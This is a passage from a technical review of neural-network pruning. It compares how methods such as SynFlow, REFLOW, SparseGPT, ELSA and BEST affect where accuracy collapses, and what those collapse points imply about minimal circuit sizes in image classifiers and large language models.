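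The difference can be much larger. When Vysogorets and Kempe randomly pruned the digit classifier LeNet-300-100 to a direct sparsity of 99%, the effective compression was about 1,000 rather than 100, because only about 270 of the roughly 2,700 surviving weights lay on a path from input to output. SynFlow left no such gap, because it gives dead weights, which lie on no such path, a score of zero and removes them in the next round. An iterative version of SNIP also leaves almost no dead weights, for the same reason.

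On LeNet-300-100, SynFlow is clearly ahead of SNIP and GraSP when accuracy is plotted against direct compression, but behind both when it is plotted against effective compression. The networks and their accuracies are the same in both plots, but only effective compression treats weights as pruned when SNIP and GraSP have disconnected them without deleting them. The ranking changes less for VGG-19 and ResNet-18, where several weights connect each pair of feature maps, so pruning is less likely to disconnect a pair completely.

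Dead weights also inflate the estimate when the number of surviving weights is taken as the size of a circuit. Deleting them leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so the smaller network gives a tighter upper bound on the minimum size. One SynFlow-style pass is enough to find them, since they score zero. Zhang and Papyan found that pruning left disconnected paths in the spiral experiments too.

### Disconnected circuits in an image classifier

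Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they use pruning to extract circuits. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) looked for small circuits that reproduce the activity of a single filter in the middle of an image classifier. A filter is a pattern detector made of kernels, small grids of weights that each connect one input channel to the filter. They scored each kernel by multiplying its activations by their gradients, then kept the highest-scoring kernels without retraining. Over 2,000 images, they measured the correlation between the circuit's response and the original filter's.

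In a version of AlexNet trained to have sparse weights, some circuits no longer contained any path from the image to the target filter:

| Relevant kernels kept | Likelihood of disconnection |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.057 |
| 0.5% | 0.298 |
| 0.1% | 0.807 |

In their first comparison of methods, Hamblin and colleagues gave disconnected circuits a correlation of 0. This is reasonable as a measure of the circuit, since a circuit with no input can't track the target filter's response. But a 0 when only 0.1% of the relevant kernels are kept (those that can affect the target filter in the full network) doesn't show that the feature needs more of them. The target filters were in the third convolutional layer or later, where even 0.1% allows about 13 kernels. A path to the third layer needs three kernels, and a path to the fifth and last layer needs five. The scoring method could have kept a complete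 path within that limit, but it kept other kernels instead.

Some features can be closely reproduced with only 13 kernels. One filter in the third layer had 12,864 relevant kernels, and Hamblin and colleagues found a circuit of 13 whose activations correlated highly with the original's. Not every feature necessarily has such a small circuit. The experiment doesn't show whether a feature whose circuit is disconnected has one, because it never tested a connected circuit of that size.

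### Signal collapse

A pruned network can fail even if every layer keeps plenty of connected weights. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, trace one such failure to batch normalisation. After a layer computes a value x for some channel, batch normalisation replaces it with

y = γ·(x − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of examples. When the trained network is used, they are stored averages.

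Pruning makes x vary less. If the inputs h_i to a unit are independent and have mean zero, the variance of their weighted sum is Σ w_i²·Var(h_i), and each pruned weight removes a term from that sum. But the stored σ still comes from the unpruned network, so dividing by it leaves y with too little variance. The next layer receives this weaker signal and weakens it again. If each layer kept 90% of the variance, 25 layers would keep 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. Real activations are rarely independent with mean zero, but the measured variances shrank in much the same way. In the image classifier MobileNet at 90% sparsity, the variance after layer 22 was below a tenth of its original value.

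By the last layers, different images produce nearly the same activations. A ResNet-20 pruned to 90% sparsity put more than 99.4% of its test images into one class.

Saikumar and Varghese's repair, REFLOW, recomputes the stored statistics. After pruning a trained network by magnitude, they run 50 batches of 128 training images through it and replace each channel's stored mean and variance with the values measured before normalisation. The procedure uses no gradients and leaves the surviving weights, γ and β unchanged. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories, it raised the accuracy of a ResNeXt-101 with 20% of its weights remaining from under 4.1% to 78.9%, and that of a ResNet-152 at the same sparsity from 0.9% to 68.2%.

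The low accuracy before the repair was therefore poor evidence that 20% of the weights were too few, or that magnitude pruning had kept the wrong 20%. The same weights under the same mask gave a good classifier once the constants matched. REFLOW can't add connections, so the ResNeXt-101 must have reached 78.9% using only the connections that pruning had kept.

The unpruned network did not quite contain this classifier ready-made, because REFLOW changes the network's function even though it changes no trainable weights. In a finished network, we can absorb the normalisation step into the weights before it. Dividing x by a new σ then has the same effect as multiplying all the surviving weights into that channel by a common factor, and a new μ has the same effect as a new bias. The result therefore falls between k_fixed, where everything keeps its trained value, and k_retrained, where the weights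 can take any values. The mask would fail an interpretability test that zeroes the pruned weights and keeps the old statistics. That would correctly show that the surviving weights alone don't reproduce the original network's behaviour, but it would be misleading as a test of whether they hold enough information for the task.

### How much accuracy the repair leaves unexplained

REFLOW often recovers only part of the loss, especially in smaller networks:

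| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Unpruned accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 60% | 85.2 | 89.5 | 91.6 |
| ResNet-20 | 80% | 54.0 | 78.5 | 91.6 |
| ResNet-20 | 90% | 11.8 | 49.2 | 91.6 |
| MobileNet | 60% | 41.9 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| MobileNet | 80% | 0.1 | 43.4 | 72.0 |

If we put the collapse point at 90% of the unpruned accuracy, REFLOW moves it from 60% to 70% sparsity for ResNet-20 and from 40% to 60% for MobileNet, among the levels tested. Beyond those points the networks still lose a lot of accuracy, possibly because of missing structure, a poor choice of mask or weights that need retraining. The repair can't separate these causes because it keeps the mask and the weights fixed.

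Saikumar and Varghese conclude that the choice of weights matters much less than the signal. They tested three second-order methods on MobileNet using only each method's choice of weights, without its adjustments to the surviving weights, and accuracy was at most about two percentage points higher than with magnitude pruning. But the methods chose almost the same weights. The masks from magnitude pruning and CHITA, one of the second-order methods, differed in 0.0018% of entries for ResNet-20 and 0.0095% for MobileNet. If these two methods collapse at the same sparsity, that is hardly independent confirmation of a limit, because their masks are nearly identical. It is also little evidence of how a very different mask would perform.

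The seven networks in the study are all convolutional image classifiers with batch normalisation. Transformers usually use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance for each input, so they have no stored statistics to go out of date. Neither does a small network with no normalisation, such as the 560-weight example. The signal may still weaken in both kinds of network, but REFLOW gives no reason to think their collapses are equally easy to repair.

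### The allocation of weights between layers

The table of 17 surviving weights showed how different rules can empty different layers of the same network. Accuracy can also collapse when a layer keeps some of its weights. *Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026), a preprint, gives an example from a small convolutional network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, most of them attacks. It measures performance by macro-F1, the average across types of a score that falls when the network misses cases of a type or wrongly assigns other traffic to it. All the pruned networks below lost weights by magnitude and then had the same further training. They differed only in how the pruning was allocated across layers.

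| Allocation | First layer | Second layer | Output layer | Total weights | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 192 | 24,576 | 4,352 | 29,120 | 0.542 |
| 80% from every layer | 38 | 4,915 | 870 | 5,823 | 0.271 |
| 80% overall, one threshold | 136 | 2,598 | 3,090 | 5,824 | 0.527 |
| First layer protected | 192 | 4,915 | 870 | 5,977 | 0.529 |

Two of these networks differ in size by a single weight, but one loses half its macro-F1 and the other loses almost nothing. Someone who had tried only removing 80% of the weights from every layer could have concluded that the task needs more than 5,823 weights.

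The first layer has 64 filters with three weights each. When pruning leaves 38 of those weights, only about 35 filters are still connected to the input. To test whether the number of weights or the number of connected filters mattered, Biswas built masks by hand that kept 96 first-layer weights. Macro-F1 fell by 0.018 when those weights were spread over all 64 filters and by 0.212 when they were concentrated in 32. With only 38 weights, though, giving one each to 38 filters did no better than the magnitude mask, perhaps because a filter with a single weight can only rescale its input.

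Recomputing the normalisation statistics helped here too, raising macro-F1 from 0.271 to 0.502 in the networks with 80% removed from every layer. However, the mechanism seems to differ from signal collapse. Correcting only the stored means gave the whole improvement, while correcting only the variances gave almost none. The repair also did nothing if applied before the further training, whereas REFLOW works without further training. Training with a heavily pruned first layer seems to have left a few channels with the wrong means, though Biswas hasn't established how.

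The evidence comes from small networks on two traffic datasets, and the repair recovered only 38% of the loss on the second. A single threshold for the whole network happened to protect the small layer here, but Vysogorets and Kempe found it completely unreliable on VGG-19. The scale of the scores can also change how a circuit is distributed across layers. When Hamblin and colleagues kept 10% of the kernels, their circuits included almost all of the first layer. After they rescaled the scores within each layer, the circuits included only 35–60% of it. Rescaling improved the match for some features and worsened it for others.

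How many weights a pruning method keeps in each layer can matter more than which ones it keeps. Vysogorets and Kempe counted the weights that SNIP, GraSP or SynFlow kept in each layer of an untrained network, then chose the same number at random. After training, at compression ratios between 10 and 100, the randomly pruned networks did about as well as those pruned by the original methods, or better. In that range, then, the weights a method keeps aren't the only ones that would work. At higher ratios, the choice of weights started to matter for some networks. On LeNet-300-100, SNIP and GraSP beat their random counterparts by a wide margin from a ratio of 100, and on VGG-19, SynFlow beat its counterpart from about 500.

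## Does a better algorithm move the collapse point?

Vysogorets and Kempe's random masks compared well with those from SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow, but all of these masks came from untrained networks, whose weights carry no information about the task yet. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) compared pruning before and after training. They pruned untrained image classifiers with several methods and trained ones by magnitude, then trained every pruned network for a full run. The table shows the highest sparsity at which the pruned networks still matched the full network's accuracy.

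| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, before training | 20% | 20% |
| SynFlow, before training | 59% | 79% |
| SNIP, before training | 59% | 89.3% |
| Magnitude, after training | 93.1% | 96.5% |

Each column gives four upper bounds on the same number, k_retrained, because the kept weights could take new values in every case. For VGG-16, the bound is 41% of the weights with SNIP and 6.9% with magnitude pruning after training. Treating the SNIP bound as the minimum would therefore overestimate it about sixfold, or more if the true minimum is below 6.9%.

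Frankle and colleagues then shuffled each mask within each layer, which kept the number of weights per layer the same but randomized their positions. Accuracy stayed the same or improved for all the methods that pruned before training, but it fell for magnitude pruning after training. The early methods had in effect chosen only how many weights to keep in each layer, since their choice of individual weights didn't improve accuracy. This was partly due to when they pruned, not just how they scored weights. When Frankle and colleagues applied SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning later in training, accuracy rose and shuffling began to reduce it. Even then, the pruned networks didn't match the full network's accuracy until pruning came nearly halfway through training, if at all.

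### Why language models seemed to stop at 60%

Large language models are a better test, because many groups have pruned the same few models. These models predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, and the usual measure of their performance is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. LLaMA-2-7B, a model from Meta with about seven billion weights, has a perplexity of 5.47 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. (Perplexities below are for WikiText-2 unless stated otherwise.)

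Retraining a model of this size is expensive, so most pruning methods for language models avoid it. SparseGPT and similar methods replace the language-modelling loss with a substitute, or surrogate, objective called layer-wise reconstruction. They run a small sample of text through the model, typically 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and prune one layer at a time. If W is a layer's original weight matrix and h its input, they look for a sparse matrix V that minimises the average of

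‖Wh − Vh‖²,

the squared difference between the original layer's output and the pruned layer's. They then move on to the next layer. This needs little memory, and each layer is a fairly simple regression problem, although finding the best sparse solution even to that is usually too expensive.

Small errors in every layer can still add up to a large loss. Both terms in the objective contain the same h, so the objective ignores any error that earlier layers have introduced into h. Suppose that each of 32 layers adds an error of 1% of the signal and amplifies the error it receives by 10%. The error in the final output is then about 200% of the signal.

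The objective also weights all of a layer's outputs equally. Suppose a layer has two outputs, a and b, and the rest of the network computes 10a. One mask changes a by 0.1 and leaves b unchanged, while another changes only b, by 0.2. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04, so layer-wise reconstruction selects the first mask, even though it changes the network's output by 1 and the second has no effect on it.

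*The Unseen Frontier* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) argues that these weaknesses explain the "sparsity wall" previously reported at around 50–60%, although one earlier study reported collapse after 70%. On LLaMA-2-7B, SparseGPT's perplexity is 7.0 at 50% sparsity, 10.2 at 60%, 27 at 70%, 107 at 80% and 1,430 at 90%. Plain magnitude pruning fails at lower sparsity, with perplexity rising from 16 at 50% to 1,924 at 60%. ALPS, which optimizes the same layer-wise objective as SparseGPT more thoroughly, fails at higher sparsity, with a perplexity of 48 at 80% and 249 at 90%. The collapse point therefore depends somewhat on the algorithm, even among methods that don't use the real loss.

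### Pruning against the real loss

Lee and colleagues return to the problem that the surrogate replaced:

minimise f(x) subject to ‖x‖₀ ≤ k.

Here x contains all the prunable weights, f is the loss on next-token prediction, and ‖x‖₀ is the number of nonzero weights. Gradient descent can lower f but has no way of enforcing the limit k. Their method, ELSA, uses a standard technique called ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers), which splits the two jobs between two copies of the weights. The copy x trains freely, the copy z has at most k nonzero weights, and a third list, u, accumulates the difference between them. Each round has three steps:

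1. Train x to reduce f(x) + (λ/2)·‖x − z + u‖². The second term pulls x towards the sparse copy, and λ sets how hard it pulls.
2. Compute x + u, keep its k largest entries, set the others to zero, and call the result z.
3. Add x − z to u.

In step 2, ELSA actually ranks the entries by their squares multiplied by an estimate of curvature, which the optimiser already has from training. Weighting by curvature made little difference to LLaMA-3.2-3B at 70% sparsity, but at 90% it lowered perplexity on C4, a large collection of web text, from 65.4 to 48.7.

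Each round computes z afresh, so a weight dropped in one round can come back in a later one. ELSA therefore isn't greedy, and it can avoid some of the mistakes greedy methods make. One example is the earlier network y = 5h₁ − 5h₂ + h₃, where h₃ alone does the whole task but greedy pruning deletes it first. The table shows ADMM on the same network with k = 1 and λ = 1, using plain magnitudes in step 2.

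| Round | x + u | Unit kept in z |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (5, −5, 1) | h₁ (tied with h₂) |
| 1 | (3.33, −1.67, 0.50) | h₁ |
| 2 | (1.67, −1.67, 0.75) | h₁ (tied with h₂) |
| 3 | (0.56, −1.11, 0.88) | h₂ |
| 4 | (0.56, −0.56, 0.94) | h₃ |
| 5 | (0, 0, 0.97) | h₃ |

Keeping only h₁ works badly, so training shrinks its weight. Meanwhile, u accumulates updates that favor h₃ until that unit overtakes the others. The weight on h₃ then approaches 1, which is the exact solution.

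ADMM can still get stuck at a solution that isn't the best. Lee and colleagues prove that, under some smoothness assumptions and with a large enough λ, ELSA can only converge to a stationary point, meaning one that stays the same after a small gradient step and another cut to k weights. In the earlier example where y = a + b and c is almost equal to a + b, keeping only a is stationary whenever λ exceeds 1, although keeping only c would be far better.

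### What ELSA achieved

At 50% sparsity, ELSA has no advantage. Its perplexity on LLaMA-2-7B is 7.5, compared with 6.7 for the best layer-wise method. At 90%, it is far ahead of the next-best method, ALPS, on every model in Lee and colleagues' main comparison.

| Model | Unpruned | ELSA, 70% | ELSA, 90% | ALPS, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 27.7 | 49.6 | 95.3 | 2,524 |
| OPT-1.3B | 14.6 | 27.1 | 61.5 | 4,590 |
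| Gemma-2-2B | 8.7 | 21.2 | 49.4 | 239 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.8 | 24.1 | 50.9 | 542 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.5 | 13.2 | 27.0 | 249 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4.9 | 11.1 | 30.2 | 231 |

These figures don't isolate the effect of changing the objective, because ELSA also used 256 times as much text as the layer-wise methods. Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner test on OPT-125M at 90% sparsity, comparing next-token loss with reconstruction error while holding the number of training steps fixed and varying the amount of data. Reconstruction did better with little data but soon stopped improving, while results with next-token loss kept improving as the data increased. The reconstruction surrogate therefore seems to impose a limit of its own, at least on this small model.

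The scores on actual tasks are less impressive. Lee and colleagues gave the pruned models seven multiple-choice tests of reading, reasoning and general knowledge. Unpruned, LLaMA-2-7B averages 59.7%. At 90% sparsity, ELSA averages 38.5% and the other methods about 32%. Random guessing would average about 36%, since three of the tests offer two answers and the other four generally offer four. ELSA's model does clearly better than guessing on two tests, ARC-Easy (41%) and HellaSwag (32%), but scores below chance (19%) on the harder version of ARC.

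### How much of the gain comes from retraining?

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the collapse can move further without ADMM. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, whose authors overlap with ELSA's, revived several older ideas in a method called BEST. It scores weights with the formula from Optimal Brain Damage, again taking the curvature from the optimiser, and ranks them across the whole network at once. It removes them in 50 rounds over the first half of training, then trains the survivors with a fixed mask. After a fraction p of the pruning phase, the sparsity is

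S·(1 − (1 − p)³),

where S is the target. With a target of 90%, the sparsity is already 52% a quarter of the way through and 79% halfway through, so the cuts get smaller as the network has less to spare.

*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ETAPS, which also prunes in stages, 32 by default. ETAPS freezes the original weights and learns corrections to a small number of them, which greatly reduces the memory it needs. Like BEST, it is greedy, meaning that it never restores a weight it has removed. Both methods beat ELSA, which can revisit its choices, so that ability can't be the main reason the collapse point moved.

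The amount of training matters a lot. The table groups results for LLaMA-2-7B at 90% sparsity by how much text each method used.

| Tokens of text | Method | Perplexity | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 million | Wanda | about 20,000 | 0.2 |
| 0.26 million | SparseGPT | 1,430 | 0.3 |
| 0.26 million | ALPS | 249 | 12.6 |
| 67 million | Wanda, then retraining | 42.4 | 6.6 |
| 67 million | ELSA | 27.0 | 7.1 |
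| 67 million | ETAPS | 21.0 | 1.7 |
| 67 million | BEST | 18.8 | 7.0 |
| 524 million | SparseGPT, then retraining | 13.4 | 41.6 |
| 524 million | Magnitude, then retraining | 13.2 | not reported |
| 524 million | BEST | 11.6 | 41.2 |

(The ETAPS time is for an H200, a faster GPU than the A100s that the other two groups timed. Jang and colleagues timed their runs at 95% sparsity rather than 90%. Their 524 million tokens came from SlimPajama, a more varied collection than the C4 text used in the 67-million-token runs.)

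Wanda is a one-shot method like SparseGPT, and retraining its pruned model lowers perplexity from about 20,000 to 42. Using ELSA instead of Wanda and retraining gives 27 with the same amount of text. Even magnitude pruning, which uses the simplest score and which Lee and colleagues found to collapse between 50% and 60% sparsity without retraining, reaches 13.2 at 90% sparsity if the remaining weights are trained on enough text. That is about half of ELSA's perplexity, though it took nearly eight times as much text. Compute alone doesn't explain the differences, since ALPS took longer than ELSA and did much worse.

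ELSA's lead over ordinary retraining may also be smaller than it looks. When Randrianantenaina and colleagues ran the comparison themselves with the same number of training sequences, Wanda with full retraining reached 31.3 and ELSA 28.0. On C4, the scores were closer, at 24.3 and 23.2. One group got 42 from the retraining baseline and another got 31, so its performance probably depends heavily on tuning.

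The choice of algorithm matters more at higher sparsities. With 524 million tokens of training in every case, Jang and colleagues got these perplexities on LLaMA-2-7B:

| Sparsity | Magnitude, retrained | Wanda, retrained | SparseGPT, retrained | BEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.7 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 13.2 | 15.6 | 13.4 | 11.6 |
| 95% | 20.5 | 21.9 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| 99% | 50.4 | 44.5 | 35.5 | 19.7 |

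At 70% sparsity, the one-shot methods have perplexities from 26 to 44,000 before retraining, but all are within 0.6 of BEST afterward. At 99%, the best of them still has almost twice BEST's perplexity after retraining. Much of BEST's advantage at 99% comes from pruning gradually. When Jang and colleagues used its score to prune in a single step and then retrained, perplexity was only 0.01 higher than with gradual pruning at 70% sparsity, but 8.7 higher at 99%.

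ETAPS shows the same pattern. Pruning straight to 50% gives a perplexity of 6.5, slightly better than the 6.7 from gradual pruning. At 90%, a single cut gives 34.2, four stages give 22.0 and 32 stages give 21.0. Rescoring the weights between stages may help here too, but Randrianantenaina and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the single cut, which does more damage than their few corrections can repair.

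### Pruning too far and growing back

ELSA, BEST and ETAPS start with a full network and prune it to the target. BRIDGE, Liu and colleagues' method for image models, starts with a network already past the collapse point and selects which weights to put back.

Liu and colleagues found that the damage was concentrated in a few parts of the network. One vision transformer collapsed between 64% and 71% sparsity, but the share of surviving channels changed noticeably in only two types of module. BRIDGE therefore looks for the layers whose internal activations differ most from the unpruned network's. A small controller, trained by reinforcement learning, divides a limited number of weights to restore among those layers. Within each layer, BRIDGE restores the removed weights that rank highest on a more informative score than the one used to prune them (for example, gradients after magnitude pruning).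 It then fine-tunes the network and rewards the controller for the gain in accuracy over ordinary pruning at the same sparsity.

This improved performance by up to 1.49% for individual weights and up to 4.77% for larger structures, and BRIDGE's search took under 10 GPU-hours per model. These gains cast some doubt on Liu and colleagues' claim that the collapse boundary is intrinsic to the model. If putting back different weights gives a better network of the same size, ordinary pruning had kept some of the wrong ones. However, the gains are small compared with those on language models, so forward pruning may already have been fairly close to what these image models could achieve with fine-tuning. The BRIDGE results can't settle this, because BRIDGE also chooses weights heuristically.

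### How much loss still counts as working?

All the language-model results depend on how much damage we accept. For LLaMA-2-7B, a perplexity within 10% of the original is at most 6.0, and none of these methods achieved that at any reported sparsity, the lowest of which was 50%. The table uses two looser limits and shows the highest tested sparsity at which each method stayed within each limit.

| Method | Perplexity below 10.9 (twice the original) | Perplexity below 30 |
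|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 60% | 60% |
| SparseGPT | 60% | 70% |
| ALPS | 60% | 70% |
| ELSA | 60% | 90% |
| Magnitude, retrained on 524 million tokens | 70% | 95% |
| BEST, 524 million tokens | 70% | 99% |

ELSA moves the collapse point from 70% to 90% under the looser limit but doesn't change it under the tighter one, at least among the levels tested. The bottom two rows may understate the true limits, because Jang and colleagues tested no levels between 70% and 90%.

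A perplexity of 30 is far better than 1,430, but a much smaller model can match it. Jang and colleagues pruned OPT-1.3B by 90.5%, to about the size of OPT-125M, and got a perplexity of 25.2, compared with 27.6 for the unpruned OPT-125M. The pruned model is only slightly better and has lost most of the large model's advantage.

BEST's perplexity on LLaMA-2-7B shows no cliff between 70% and 99% sparsity, where it rises from 7.5 to 19.7. Other measures fall much faster. Jang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, a newer model, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and factual questions without multiple-choice answers (NQ-Open):

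| Measure | Unpruned | 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.9 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 16.1 | 23.4 |
| Mathematics (% correct) | 87.6 | 28.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Factual questions (% correct) | 25.9 | 14.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 1.0 |

BEST also collapses, and for mathematics it does so before 70% sparsity, where perplexity still looks healthy. In one problem, a worker did five hours of overtime at $12 an hour. The 70% sparse model worked out the overtime rate correctly but added $12 rather than $60 to her pay. The 95% sparse model only repeated fragments of the question.

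A multi-step answer is correct only if every step is correct, so a modest rise in errors per step could cause a steep fall in correct answers. The retraining text, which was general and not selected for mathematics, may also matter. Jang and colleagues suggest that targeted training could recover some of the lost ability. If it did, this collapse point would move as well.

### What happened to the original weights?

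ELSA and BEST both adjust the surviving weights on tens or hundreds of millions of tokens, so their results bound k_retrained, not the size of any circuit in the original model. Their loss also rewards predicting the right next token, whether or not the original model would have predicted it. Layer-wise reconstruction is worse for compression partly because it has to reproduce the original model's internal activations, but that restriction has some value for understanding the original model.

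ETAPS gives the most useful evidence about how much has to change, because it corrects a limited number of weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Its smallest reported budget on LLaMA-2-7B works out to roughly 20 million corrections. About 650 million prunable weights survive at 90% sparsity, so at least 97% of them keep their original values. The corrections reduce perplexity from 463 to 20.7.

The original weights may very nearly contain a sparse model of this quality and need only a few repairs. But 20 million corrections could also hold a lot of new learning, and they affect the mask too, since ETAPS scores weights in the corrected model. The figure of 463 also comes from a single mask. It is already much better than the 6,477 that Randrianantenaina and colleagues got from Wanda or the 48,000 from magnitude pruning, both of which also leave the surviving weights unchanged. A better search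 over masks might therefore lower it further.

In the best evidence here, LLaMA-2-7B still collapses near the old collapse point when the surviving weights are left unchanged. Wanda's perplexity is 6.9 at 50% sparsity, 10.8 at 60% and 76 at 70%. These results put the bound on k_fixed at 40–50% of the weights, depending on the tolerance, while the bound on k_retrained at a perplexity of 30 has fallen to 1%.

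## Do pruning and training find a small solution that is known to exist?

The collapse points for LLaMA-2-7B are upper bounds on the size of its minimal circuit, and nobody knows how far above it they lie. Some tasks allow a better test because someone has already worked out a small solution by hand. If a pruned network collapses at a much larger size than that solution, its collapse point isn't the minimum.

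Fischer and Burkholz (2021), in *Plant 'n' Seek*, hid small working networks inside large random ones and checked whether pruning could find them. They looked for two kinds of lottery ticket. A strong ticket works with its starting weights unchanged, so it gives an upper bound on k_fixed for the random network. A weak ticket works only after training, so it gives a bound on k_retrained.

### How to hide a small network in a large one

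A large random network might contain a small solution by chance, but this is hard to rely on. Suppose a neuron in the small network has three nonzero parameters, and a random neuron must match each to within 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The probability of matching all three is about 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so a layer of 100 random neurons has no match about 90% of the time. Fischer and Burkholz prove a bound on this kind of matching for whole networks, but it guarantees a solution in a network of practical width only if the solution is extremely sparse. They have to plant less sparse solutions in the network themselves.

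Simply copying the solution's weights into the large network would make them easy to find. A few weights have to do the work of many, so they would be much larger than the random weights around them, and magnitude pruning would keep them. Fischer and Burkholz therefore rescale them, one layer at a time:

1. Take a neuron from the small network and list its nonzero parameters, θ.
2. For each unused neuron in the same layer of the large network, take the parameters in the corresponding positions, m, and compute the scale λ = θ·m/‖m‖², which brings λm as close as possible to θ.
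3. Choose the neuron for which ‖θ − λm‖ is smallest, and replace its parameters m with θ/λ.
4. In the next layer, multiply the weights that read from this neuron by λ to undo the scaling, then repeat the procedure there.

For example, if θ is (6, −4) and the best match is m = (0.3, −0.1), then λ is 22 and the planted weights are about (0.27, −0.18), similar to the values they replace. The neuron's output is 22 times too small, but the next layer makes up for it. This works because a ReLU unit replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so multiplying its input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor.

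### Three tasks

The simplest task, called ReLU, is to compute max(0, x) from a single input x. A network of depth 5 can do this with a path of five positive weights, one in each layer. A negative first weight would let negative inputs through instead of positive ones, and a negative weight in a later layer would block the signal or reverse its sign.

With one input, one output and four hidden layers of 100 units, the large network has 30,200 weights, so keeping only five gives a sparsity of 99.98%. The network has 100⁴, or 100 million, paths from input to output. A path works if all five of its weights are positive. Each weight is positive with probability 1/2, so a random path works with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, and about three million paths should work. A solution therefore doesn't need to be planted, although Fischer and Burkholz set the biases along a working path to zero to make the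 task easier.

They remark that even random pruning has a considerable chance of finding such a path. That is true if we choose complete paths at random, which would take about 32 attempts on average. But random pruning chooses individual weights, and if it keeps one in each layer, the chance that those five weights connect is only one in 100 million. The solution is easy to find by following positive weights from the input.

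In the Circle task, the network receives a point's two coordinates and classifies which of four concentric rings the point lies in. The planted solution uses the rings' symmetry. Its first two layers replace both coordinates with their absolute values, which folds the plane into one quarter. Later layers fold it again, and each fold halves the range of possible angles. Once the range is narrow, the coordinate along the last fold is close to the distance from the centre. A depth-5 network doesn't have room for many folds, so a later layer improves the estimate by approximating the squares of the remaining coordinates with straight line segments.

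Helix has one input and three outputs, which trace a three-dimensional spiral. The planted solution approximates the curved coordinates with line segments in its early layers, then passes the results through the remaining layers unchanged. Fischer and Burkholz placed most of the solution's neurons near the input because pruning methods tend to keep more neurons there. This should have made the solution easier to find.

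### What pruning found

Fischer and Burkholz tested SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow, magnitude pruning and random pruning on networks of depth 5 and width 100. They tried keeping weights at only a few levels, which were 100%, 50%, 10%, 1% and the size of the known solution, which is below 1%.

They first pruned the untrained networks in one shot, then trained what remained. All the methods, even random pruning, found weak tickets for Circle and ReLU at moderate sparsities. None found one for Helix, and none found one for any task when 1% of the weights or fewer remained. Many of the failures were layer collapses. SynFlow suffered them too at extreme sparsities, even with 100 rounds of pruning. (Its guarantee holds only if each round removes little enough.)

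The results improved when they alternated pruning with brief training for ten rounds, resetting the surviving weights each time as Frankle and Carbin had done. To end with 1% of the weights, they removed about 37% of the remaining weights in each round. The table shows the smallest fraction at which any method succeeded.

| Procedure | Circle | ReLU | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot pruning, then training | 10% | 10% | none |
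| Ten rounds, then training | planted size | 10% | 10% |

On ReLU, 10% of the weights is about 3,020, but five are enough. The next level tested was 1%, so a finer sweep might have found a ticket with a few hundred weights. Even 1%, or 302 weights, would be about 60 times the size of the known solution.

This is strong evidence that a collapse point can be far above the minimum, even on a trivial task. It also weakens the argument that a drop shared by several methods reflects a property of the networks. Fischer and Burkholz point out that the one-shot methods show a similar drop at around 1% of the weights on image classifiers of different designs. We don't know the smallest solution for those classifiers, but on this task the same methods failed at about the same fraction even though a smaller solution existed.

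The problem persisted when the setting changed. Training on data without noise helped very little, and widening the network to 1,000 units on Circle didn't remove the problem either. At depth 3, the one-shot methods found no tickets.

### How much does the Circle result count for?

SynFlow's success on Circle, by contrast, shows that greedy pruning can reach a very small solution when the score and schedule suit the task. With ten rounds of pruning and training, SynFlow reached the size of the planted solution, which people had designed by hand to be extremely sparse, and the resulting network learned the task. SynFlow's surviving size would therefore have been about as good an estimate of the minimum as the size of the planted solution.

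However, SynFlow probably didn't find the planted network itself, because that network works without training and none of the five methods produced one that did. SynFlow must have kept a different set of weights that could learn the task. If many masks of that size can be trained, a pruning method may not need to find one particular mask, which makes the result more encouraging for pruning in one respect. The result is less encouraging for interpretability, which aims to find the circuit that is already there.

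The result also doesn't show that SynFlow reached the minimum size. Fischer and Burkholz didn't prove that their Circle solution was the smallest possible, and they didn't test smaller sizes, where SynFlow might still have worked.

The method didn't have the same success on the two regression tasks, where the output has to be a number rather than a class. Circle may tolerate more error, because a classifier can get the numbers somewhat wrong and still choose the right ring. At the levels tested, the same method came close to a known solution on one task and missed by a factor of at least 60 on another. How close its collapse point is to the minimum therefore depends on the task, and without a known solution, we couldn't tell from the collapse alone.

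In some respects, these experiments also make pruning harder than it is in ordinary practice. The rescaling is designed to hide the useful weights, whereas training often makes them larger. Fischer and Burkholz also didn't test rewinding to an early step of training, which earlier work had found necessary for larger networks. Their results are therefore better evidence about the search for lottery tickets than about pruning a fully trained network.

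### Tickets that work without training

SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning unsurprisingly fail to find strong tickets, since they weren't designed to. Edge-popup, which Ramanujan and colleagues published in 2020, was designed for this purpose. It freezes every weight at its random starting value and trains a separate score for each one, using only the highest-scoring weights to compute the output. A weight that has dropped out can return if its score rises, so the method can correct earlier choices.

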